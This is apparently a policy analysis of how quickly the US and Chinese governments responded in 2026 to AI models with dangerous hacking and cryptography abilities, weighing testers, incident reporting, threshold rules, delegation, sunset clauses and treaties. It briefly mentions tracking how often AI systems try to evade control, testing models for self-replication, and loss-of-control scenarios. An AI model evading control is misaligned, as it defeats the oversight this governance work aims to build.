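Analysts disagree about whether China needed a new power to control the release and use of AI models. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) argued in July that the country's existing rules gave regulators no standard way to block a model before its release or decide who could use it. Trivium thought Beijing had watched Washington control access to Mythos and wanted a similar power.

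Hogue-Spears argues that China has had a pre-release check since 2023, because companies must register a chatbot before they open it to the public. Regulators would only need to add questions about hacking to the registration form.

Much of the disagreement can be resolved by specifying what is being released and to whom. The 2023 measures cover services offered to the Chinese public but exempt research and internal tools. They also don't control who abroad may use or download a model. A Chinese version of Project Glasswing, open to a few dozen companies but not the public, could also fall outside them. Trivium is therefore right that there was no standard procedure for the releases that worried governments in 2026.

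Hogue-Spears is also right that the lack of a procedure would do little to constrain Beijing. The Manus order undid a completed sale although no rule specifically covered the technology. Chinese developers also talk to regulators informally and know what has happened to companies that displeased the party, so a phone call from the relevant office would probably delay a release.

But someone has to know that the call is necessary. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* notes that GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both came out after Mythos without visible official scrutiny, and that the government did not seem to test new models for skill at hacking or biology. One of its writers adds that everyone in China with enough expertise to brief the leadership also has a stake in the AI race. An engineer whose company needs to launch a model has a reason to play down what the model can do. If engineers do this, the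 information problem will be much more serious than it was with Mythos, because the unwelcome news will be about a Chinese product.

ChinaTalk's forecasts differed on what Beijing would do with a Chinese model as capable as Mythos. In three of them, a limited release to ministries and large companies was the most likely outcome or tied for it, with a probability between 45% and 65%. Those three gave a 10%, 15% and 20% chance that the state would keep the model secret, while a fourth gave 45%. ChinaTalk also suggested that a limited release could become very slow, as officials told to evaluate a model before anyone uses it might never finish, because whoever approved it would be blamed for any attack.

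### Are open societies at a disadvantage?

The boldest case for autocratic control of AI is *Why China Will Rule AI*, by the editor of the magazine Noema (Gardels, 2026). Gardels argues that power in the West has become so dispersed that no institution has the authority to impose control. Scientists and the pope issue warnings, companies offer suggestions that look self-serving, legislators fall behind, and the president dismisses the danger as a hoax. In Gardels's view, the Chinese Communist Party does have that authority and will not let a machine threaten its rule.

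If Gardels meant that China would act sooner, the events of 2026 are evidence against his view. The United States imposed a binding restriction 126 days before China did. It acted within three days of a release, against the wishes of a company then among the most valuable in the country, and the company obeyed within a day. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that open societies have no authority that can control AI.

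Gardels's main evidence about China is Chen's article, but an article by a minister doesn't bind anyone. In the text in 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), Chen also listed the failure of existing laws and institutions to keep up with AI among its dangers, which is the same complaint Gardels makes about the West. When the commerce ministry acted a month later, it had already consulted the main companies and offered them exceptions. China's rulers may not need anyone's consent, but they wanted the country's AI companies to keep selling abroad.

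Gardels's argument is stronger on whether governments keep rules in place. The US government dropped its only binding measure after 18 days, lobbying reportedly cut its proposed testing period by two-thirds, and Congress did not create a licensing system. The American record in 2026 is not encouraging for dangers that require a government to keep an unpopular rule in place for years. China's registration duty is much milder than the American ban, but it was designed to remain in force until a permanent measure replaces it.

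Even so, the two governments faced different problems. Mythos was an American model on American computers, so Washington could restrict it with one letter to one company. Beijing could only improve its own defences, which it would be unlikely to announce, or restrict Chinese models that were not yet as dangerous. China still had no model of that class in July, although Z.ai's co-founder had said in June that it would have one by the end of the year. Waiting until October to regulate such models may therefore have been sensible.

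For the same reason, it would be unfair to call China's 192 days a delay in the usual sense. A better test will come when a Chinese company finishes a model as capable as Mythos. Gardels will have much stronger evidence if officials find out what the model can do before its release and limit access within days, but very little if the ministries start meeting only after the company puts it online.

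The speed of the American response is also weak evidence that democracies in general adapt quickly. Every fast step came from the president or a department under him, using powers that did not need a new vote in Congress. On 12 June the United States in effect had a single veto player, as an autocracy is supposed to. The decision that day bypassed both Congress and the courts, so it does not refute the theory that legislatures and courts make democracies slow. Some of the speed may reflect the weakening of limits on the president in 2025, though Biden's order on AI also bypassed Congress.

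Openness may have helped more before any government acted. Anthropic published what its model could do, outsiders could examine some of the flaws, and the British institute tested the model and reported the results. A Chinese company that made the same discovery might tell only the state. The Chinese government could then respond quickly to protect its own networks, while the rest of the world learned of the danger from the first attacks.

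The two political systems were also trying to control somewhat different things. Gardels notes that for the party, aligning AI with human values means aligning it with the party, but a politically obedient model can still be dangerous.

### Weaknesses in codes

Governments were still responding to Mythos when another capability surprise arrived. In November, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by experts, had found two weaknesses in an old form of RSA, a method of encrypting and signing data. OpenAI and Anthropic also found weaknesses and told the American government about them. In early December, *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked the two companies to pause their research on cryptography and leave any further work to a small team in contact with the agency.

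On 5 December, day 242, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) said that the companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. It also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. It did not announce a pause.

Once again the companies knew first, and the American government responded by asking for secrecy. It evidently had people who could understand the findings and the standing to make that request. But the NSA both protects American codes and breaks foreign ones, so it has mixed motives for wanting a weakness kept secret. Other governments and most businesses use the same encryption and can't yet judge the danger for themselves.

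The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser objected to a slowdown in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She favours careful disclosure, but argues that nobody can count on a discovery staying inside one country or a few companies. If she is right, a pause would mainly delay the people designing replacements for weak encryption. Replacing it across banks, phones and government networks takes years, so secrecy helps only if that work has already begun.

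## What could make democratic AI safety rules faster, and at what cost?

How much a slow response matters depends on how quickly AI improves in the meantime. If an ability doubles every *d* months and a government takes *L* months to respond, the ability will have grown by this factor when the rule arrives:

*growth during the delay = 2^(L/d)*

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had AI models choose and interpret experiments for eight AI research tasks while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. They measured the models' efficiency by comparing how much computing the models and human experts needed to reach the same score. Since December 2025, the best models' efficiency has doubled every 3.0 months, with a plausible range of 1.7 to 5.0 months. Their final scores, regardless of computing used, doubled only every 14.6 months.

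The table applies these rates to the 66 days the United States took to impose a binding measure after the announcement of Mythos Preview, and to China's 192 days.

| Doubling time | Growth in 66 days | Growth in 192 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 months | 2.4 times | 13 times |
| 3.0 months | 1.7 times | 4.3 times |
| 5.0 months | 1.4 times | 2.4 times |
| 14.6 months | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |

These figures are only an illustration. Choosing experiments well isn't dangerous in itself, and hacking or weapons design may improve at a different rate. The tasks ran on a single chip and came with quick, reliable scoring, which real research often lacks. The fast trend also rests on less than a year of new models. Extended over the 1,198 days that the EU's AI Act took from proposal to entry into force, it would imply growth of almost 9,000 times, which isn't credible. Danger also may not rise smoothly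 with ability, because a model that can complete most steps of an attack may be harmless until it can complete them all.

The formula is more useful for comparing remedies. If the ability doubles every three months, responding a month sooner means it is about 21% lower when the rule arrives. If it doubles every 14.6 months, it is about 5% lower. Saving a month has the same effect whether the government notices, decides or acts sooner, so it makes sense to start with the stage that can be shortened with the fewest drawbacks.

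### Testers and reports

Of the ways to make safety rules faster, noticing new AI abilities sooner probably has the smallest drawbacks. A permanent team that can test models before release lets a government learn about a new ability without waiting for an attack. Britain's AI Security Institute published its tests of Mythos Preview within six days of the model's announcement, and two days later the government wrote to business leaders with advice.

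In *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, Jimmy Farrell (2026) gives much of the credit to the institute's hiring. It can pay technical experts twice the usual civil service salary because the government counts the cost as research spending, and it can get new posts approved faster. The EU's AI Office offered its technology specialists yearly contracts for at most six years. Its lead scientific adviser post was still vacant in April 2026, although applications had opened in late 2024.

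However, the British institute has no legal right to see a model, so a company that dislikes its findings could withhold the next one. The institute's staff may also go easy on companies they used to work for or hope to join. According to *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), two successive British governments made hiring researchers from leading AI companies a performance target for the institute. A legal right of access, which the EU now has, would make evaluators less dependent on companies' goodwill but wouldn't remove this conflict of interest.

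Duties to report incidents also help governments notice problems, and they can reveal that an existing rule isn't working. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, describe several of the deadlines that developers face:

| Rules | Type of incident | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
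| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| New York | Safety incidents | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| California | Most other critical safety incidents | 15 days |

Aviation provides a good precedent. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which doesn't regulate them, and those who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. The EU's code borrows part of this idea by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

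Incidents can be hard to define. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* warns that a narrow reading of the Act's definition could leave out cybersecurity breaches, which the voluntary code includes. A very broad definition would give officials more reports than they could handle, and the Defense Science Board found that American officials already had trouble choosing which warnings to act on.

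A dangerous ability may also cause no incident until it is too late. Winter and Bullock point out that a company could probably have legally released a model like Mythos Preview without warning. They want federal protection for employees who report serious dangers even when nobody has broken a law. California's protection covers only staff whose work involves catastrophic risk.

Routine reports would fill some of this gap. The Biden administration proposed that developers regularly tell the Commerce Department about their safety tests and security. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. The government abandoned the plan after Trump revoked Biden's order. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests that governments also collect confidential figures on how companies divide their computing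 power and how often their AI systems try to evade control. With these figures, governments could notice AI research speeding up before a new model made it obvious.

### Deciding before the surprise

A threshold rule speeds up decisions because politicians debate the response beforehand. The rule might require a developer to delay release if a model can break into a well-defended network without help. AI companies already make voluntary "if-then" commitments of this kind.

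Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, want governments to settle in advance who will act, and with what legal authority, money and expertise. They listed 65 things a government might need to do in an AI crisis and rated 13 of them against a range of scenarios. In most cases, the government could not do them in time without preparing. In some scenarios where people lose control of an AI system, 12 of the 13 were indispensable, so a single gap could make the whole response fail. The ratings are rough because they came from the research team and no item had more than two raters.

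Preparing for one threat can leave a country unready for another. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans did not anticipate a virus that people without symptoms could spread. AI thresholds can also go out of date quickly. The California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, DeepSeek released R1, built on a model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Even when everyone accepts a threshold, a company and its regulator may disagree about whether a model has crossed it.

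*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) proposes a different kind of threshold, an "automatability trigger". Legislators would pass a law now, but it would take effect only when AI could do much of the work of complying with it. The paper's example is a ban on exporting models that help untrained people make pathogens. The ban would take effect one month after the commerce secretary found that an automated test could identify such models for no more than $10,000 each, with error rates of at most 1%.

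This could speed up the decision because legislators who worry about the burden on small companies would know the maximum cost of testing. But the dangerous models might arrive before the cheap test, as O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge. Even with a 1% error rate, about half of the models the test flagged could be harmless. If 10 of 1,000 models were dangerous, the test would catch nearly all of them but would also flag about 10 of the 990 safe ones, so someone would still have to check every flagged model.

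### Who gets the power?

Legislators can also save time by passing one broad law and letting an agency update the details. Congress enacted only 27 bills in 2023. Under a broad law, an agency could have corrected California's $100 million threshold without a new vote, so delegation makes it faster both to set rules and to fix them. China's internet regulator works this way, and the EU lets its AI Office decide which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk.

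Agencies are less accountable to voters than legislators are, and the companies they regulate may gain too much influence over them. Delegation has also become less stable in the United States. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Court overturned a 91-year-old precedent and let presidents fire the heads of independent agencies at will. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* explains that the Federal Reserve is an exception. A president could press a new AI agency to act within days, and the next president could reverse its rules just as quickly. Companies that expected a reversal might delay complying.

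Existing emergency and export powers are faster still, because a president can use them without any new law. The United States used them for its 12 June ban on foreign use of two Anthropic models. But courts may later decide that the president never had the power. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that a 1977 emergency law did not authorise tariffs (Hickey, 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*). The tariffs had reached 145% on some Chinese goods, according to the American Society of International Law. The ruling came just over a year after the first tariffs took effect, and companies had already paid them and reorganised their supply chains.

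The same could happen to AI rules. Biden's order was based on the Defense Production Act, which Congress wrote mainly to secure supplies for national defence. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that the government would need explicit authority from Congress to classify AI research or stop companies from publishing their models.

Winter and Bullock deliberately leave wider emergency powers out of their proposals. They think the Pentagon abused powers meant for wars and foreign enemies when it punished Anthropic over a contract dispute. They concede that a president might need to take similar steps just as quickly in a real emergency. One compromise would be for Congress to approve a narrow power in advance, such as the power to delay a model for 30 days if government evaluators flag it, with a quick appeal to a court. This would be slower than an emergency order, but harder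 to misuse and more likely to survive a legal challenge.

### Rules that expire

A sunset clause ends a rule on a fixed date unless legislators renew it, so flawed rules should be corrected sooner. The International Center for Law & Economics recommends sunset clauses and compulsory reviews for AI rules. Sunset clauses shift the burden from a rule's opponents to its supporters, because a single veto player can end the rule by blocking renewal, whereas a permanent law stays in force if one veto player blocks repeal.

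A sunset clause can shorten the expected time to a sound policy. Suppose an emergency rule takes 20 days to make and is wrong 60% of the time. If nobody corrects a bad rule for 300 days, the expected time is 20 + 0.6 × 300 = 200 days. If a sunset clause ends the rule after 90 days and legislators then replace it with a sound one, the expected time falls to 20 + 0.6 × 90 = 74 days. The slower but more careful government B in the original example needed 150 days, so the emergency rule is the faster route here only if it has the sunset clause.

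But a deadlocked legislature could let a good AI rule lapse on day 90. The American ban on assault weapons, passed in 1994, lapsed ten years later because Congress did not renew it. Legislators might instead renew everything. The Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, set 16 surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress later made 14 of them permanent.

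Emergency powers can outlast the emergency even when they need renewal every year. President Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents kept renewing it for more than four decades. A sunset clause is more likely to force a real review if the legislature must vote on renewal and an outside body must publish evidence on how the rule has worked.

### Can AI speed up the regulators?

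Much of the delay in carrying out and revising rules comes from paperwork. O'Keefe and Frazier cite a government estimate that an American environmental impact statement takes 1,675 days on average. They think AI systems could draft many versions of a rule, analyse comments from companies and answer questions about compliance almost instantly. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) cites a finding that nearly half of major US federal agencies had already tried AI by 2020 for tasks such as analysing regulations and choosing targets for enforcement.

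AI can't remove the time people need to agree. The EU took 250 days to postpone its high-risk AI rules. If drafting and analysis had taken 60 of those days and AI had cut that to five, the law would still have taken 195 days. In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Tan and colleagues hope AI can also speed up the bargaining by representing people's values, and their reasons for holding them, more fully than votes or surveys do. This is still mostly theory. AI also can't shorten deliberate delays, such as a rule that makes companies wait six months before publishing a model.

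Officials may also come to rely on AI advice they can't check. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, suggests learning from administrative law, which already deals with agencies that know more than the legislators and judges who oversee them. But Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, observes that delegating to agencies works because legislators can judge an agency's performance and take its powers back. Both become harder if the AI system understands the officials far better than they understand it.

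If a regulator uses a model made by a company it regulates, the company could gain influence without lobbying, since a slight bias in its favor could affect thousands of small decisions. Regulators could reduce this risk by comparing advice from several companies' models, and by using AI first for work that people can easily check, such as finding contradictions between two rules.

### Which kind of speed is worth the cost?

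These remedies differ most in what happens when they go wrong. A false alarm from evaluators wastes some of officials' time and may mean a company has to answer extra questions, but if a president bans a model by mistake, hospitals and banks may lose a tool they were using to repair their systems. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that the abilities that seem to justify restrictions are often the ones allied defenders need, and the June ban cut those defenders off.

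Chan and colleagues warn that rapid progress could push governments into hasty restrictions that are too broad or impossible to enforce. Better information makes such mistakes less likely, so evaluators and reporting requirements can improve decisions as well as speed them up. Emergency powers speed up decisions without making them better informed. A government that has only emergency powers will probably either use them too broadly or be afraid to use them.

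It therefore makes sense to spend first on people and information, then agree on narrow powers, and keep broad emergency powers for cases nobody planned for. Mengesha and colleagues offer some support for this order. They ranked government abilities under several strategies, from helping in as many scenarios as possible to insuring against the worst. Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under most of them. But containing AI systems already in use ranked first when they counted only measures that could stop a crisis outright, which suggests that even a government with excellent evaluators also needs the power to intervene.

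### What would help an autocracy?

China needs less help making decisions. Its weak points are honest reporting and outside criticism, and a new reporting system won't fix them if people are afraid to use it. After the 2003 SARS outbreak, China built an online system for hospitals to report infectious diseases directly to national health officials. When the new coronavirus appeared in Wuhan in 2019, hospitals deferred to local officials, and the system did not give Beijing the intended early warning.

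China's national emergency plan has listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases since February 2025. Guidelines issued that September describe ten kinds of AI incident and four levels of severity. Zhang and colleagues consider prevention underdeveloped, and want China to require tests for catastrophic risks and plans prepared in advance for dangerous models. Four of the six authors work at Chinese universities, so technical criticism of this kind seems acceptable in China.

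In November 2025, a state research institute also reported that it had tested fifteen code-writing models from three Chinese developers and rated two of them high-risk. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its own models for hacking and self-replication but has not published the results. If the government required companies to publish such results, with the most dangerous details removed, outside experts could find mistakes that officials and companies had missed.

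An autocracy could also copy the aviation system and let engineers report dangers to a body that neither builds nor promotes AI. But engineers would use it only if they believed the promise to protect them. In a democracy, they could go to court or to a newspaper if the government broke that promise, while in China they would have to trust the party to keep it even when a report embarrassed a powerful minister. Tests by foreigners avoid this problem because the testers have no career in China to lose, but the tests help only if Chinese officials take the results seriously.

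### When two rivals must act

Even an ideal domestic system can't fully protect a country from a model built elsewhere. If two rival countries each have a model that can attack banks, the banks remain exposed until both governments act. Suppose the United States and China had each had such a model in April 2026 and had taken as long as they actually did to impose their first binding measures. The United States would have acted after 66 days and China after 192. Cutting the American response to 30 days would still have left only one measure in force until day 192.

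The United States was ahead, and according to one forecast, China was nine to eleven months behind Mythos Preview. The leading country can use such a gap to repair software and negotiate with its rival. But the gap shrinks if it slows its own companies, so each government has a reason to wait for the other to slow its companies first.

A simple game shows when this fear prevents action. Suppose each government gains 20 if both restrict a dangerous technology and nothing if neither does. If only one restricts it, that government loses 5 and its rival gains 15. Each should then restrict the technology if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. If the rival instead gained 25, neither government would restrict the technology, however much it trusted the other. The governments mainly need a way to reassure each other in the first case, but they need an agreement with inspections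 and penalties in the second.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty. Winter and Bullock think a treaty banning frontier AI development would be a bad idea and has no realistic chance in the near future. They doubt that restrictions in democracies alone would reduce the long-term danger, because research would continue in autocracies. Yet the two proposals recommend similar first steps, including confidential reports from AI companies to the government and a government team that can assess new models. These steps would be useful with or without a treaty, and verifying a treaty would require people who understand the models.

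Rival governments have quickly agreed to share warnings in the past. The Chernobyl disaster led to a convention that requires governments to notify other countries of a nuclear accident that could send radiation across a border. It took effect in October 1986, 184 days after the explosion. The Soviet Union ratified it that December, and the United States in 1988. Governments could agree so quickly partly because the convention required them to share information, not to give up reactors.

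A similar agreement for AI could require governments to warn each other about models that can break widely used software or encryption. It would be harder to enforce, because Swedish instruments could detect radiation from Chernobyl, but other countries have no way to detect a model's new ability inside a company's data centre. Rivals could also learn from a warning what it is possible to build. Governments might therefore share the fixes first and the details of the model later, if at all.
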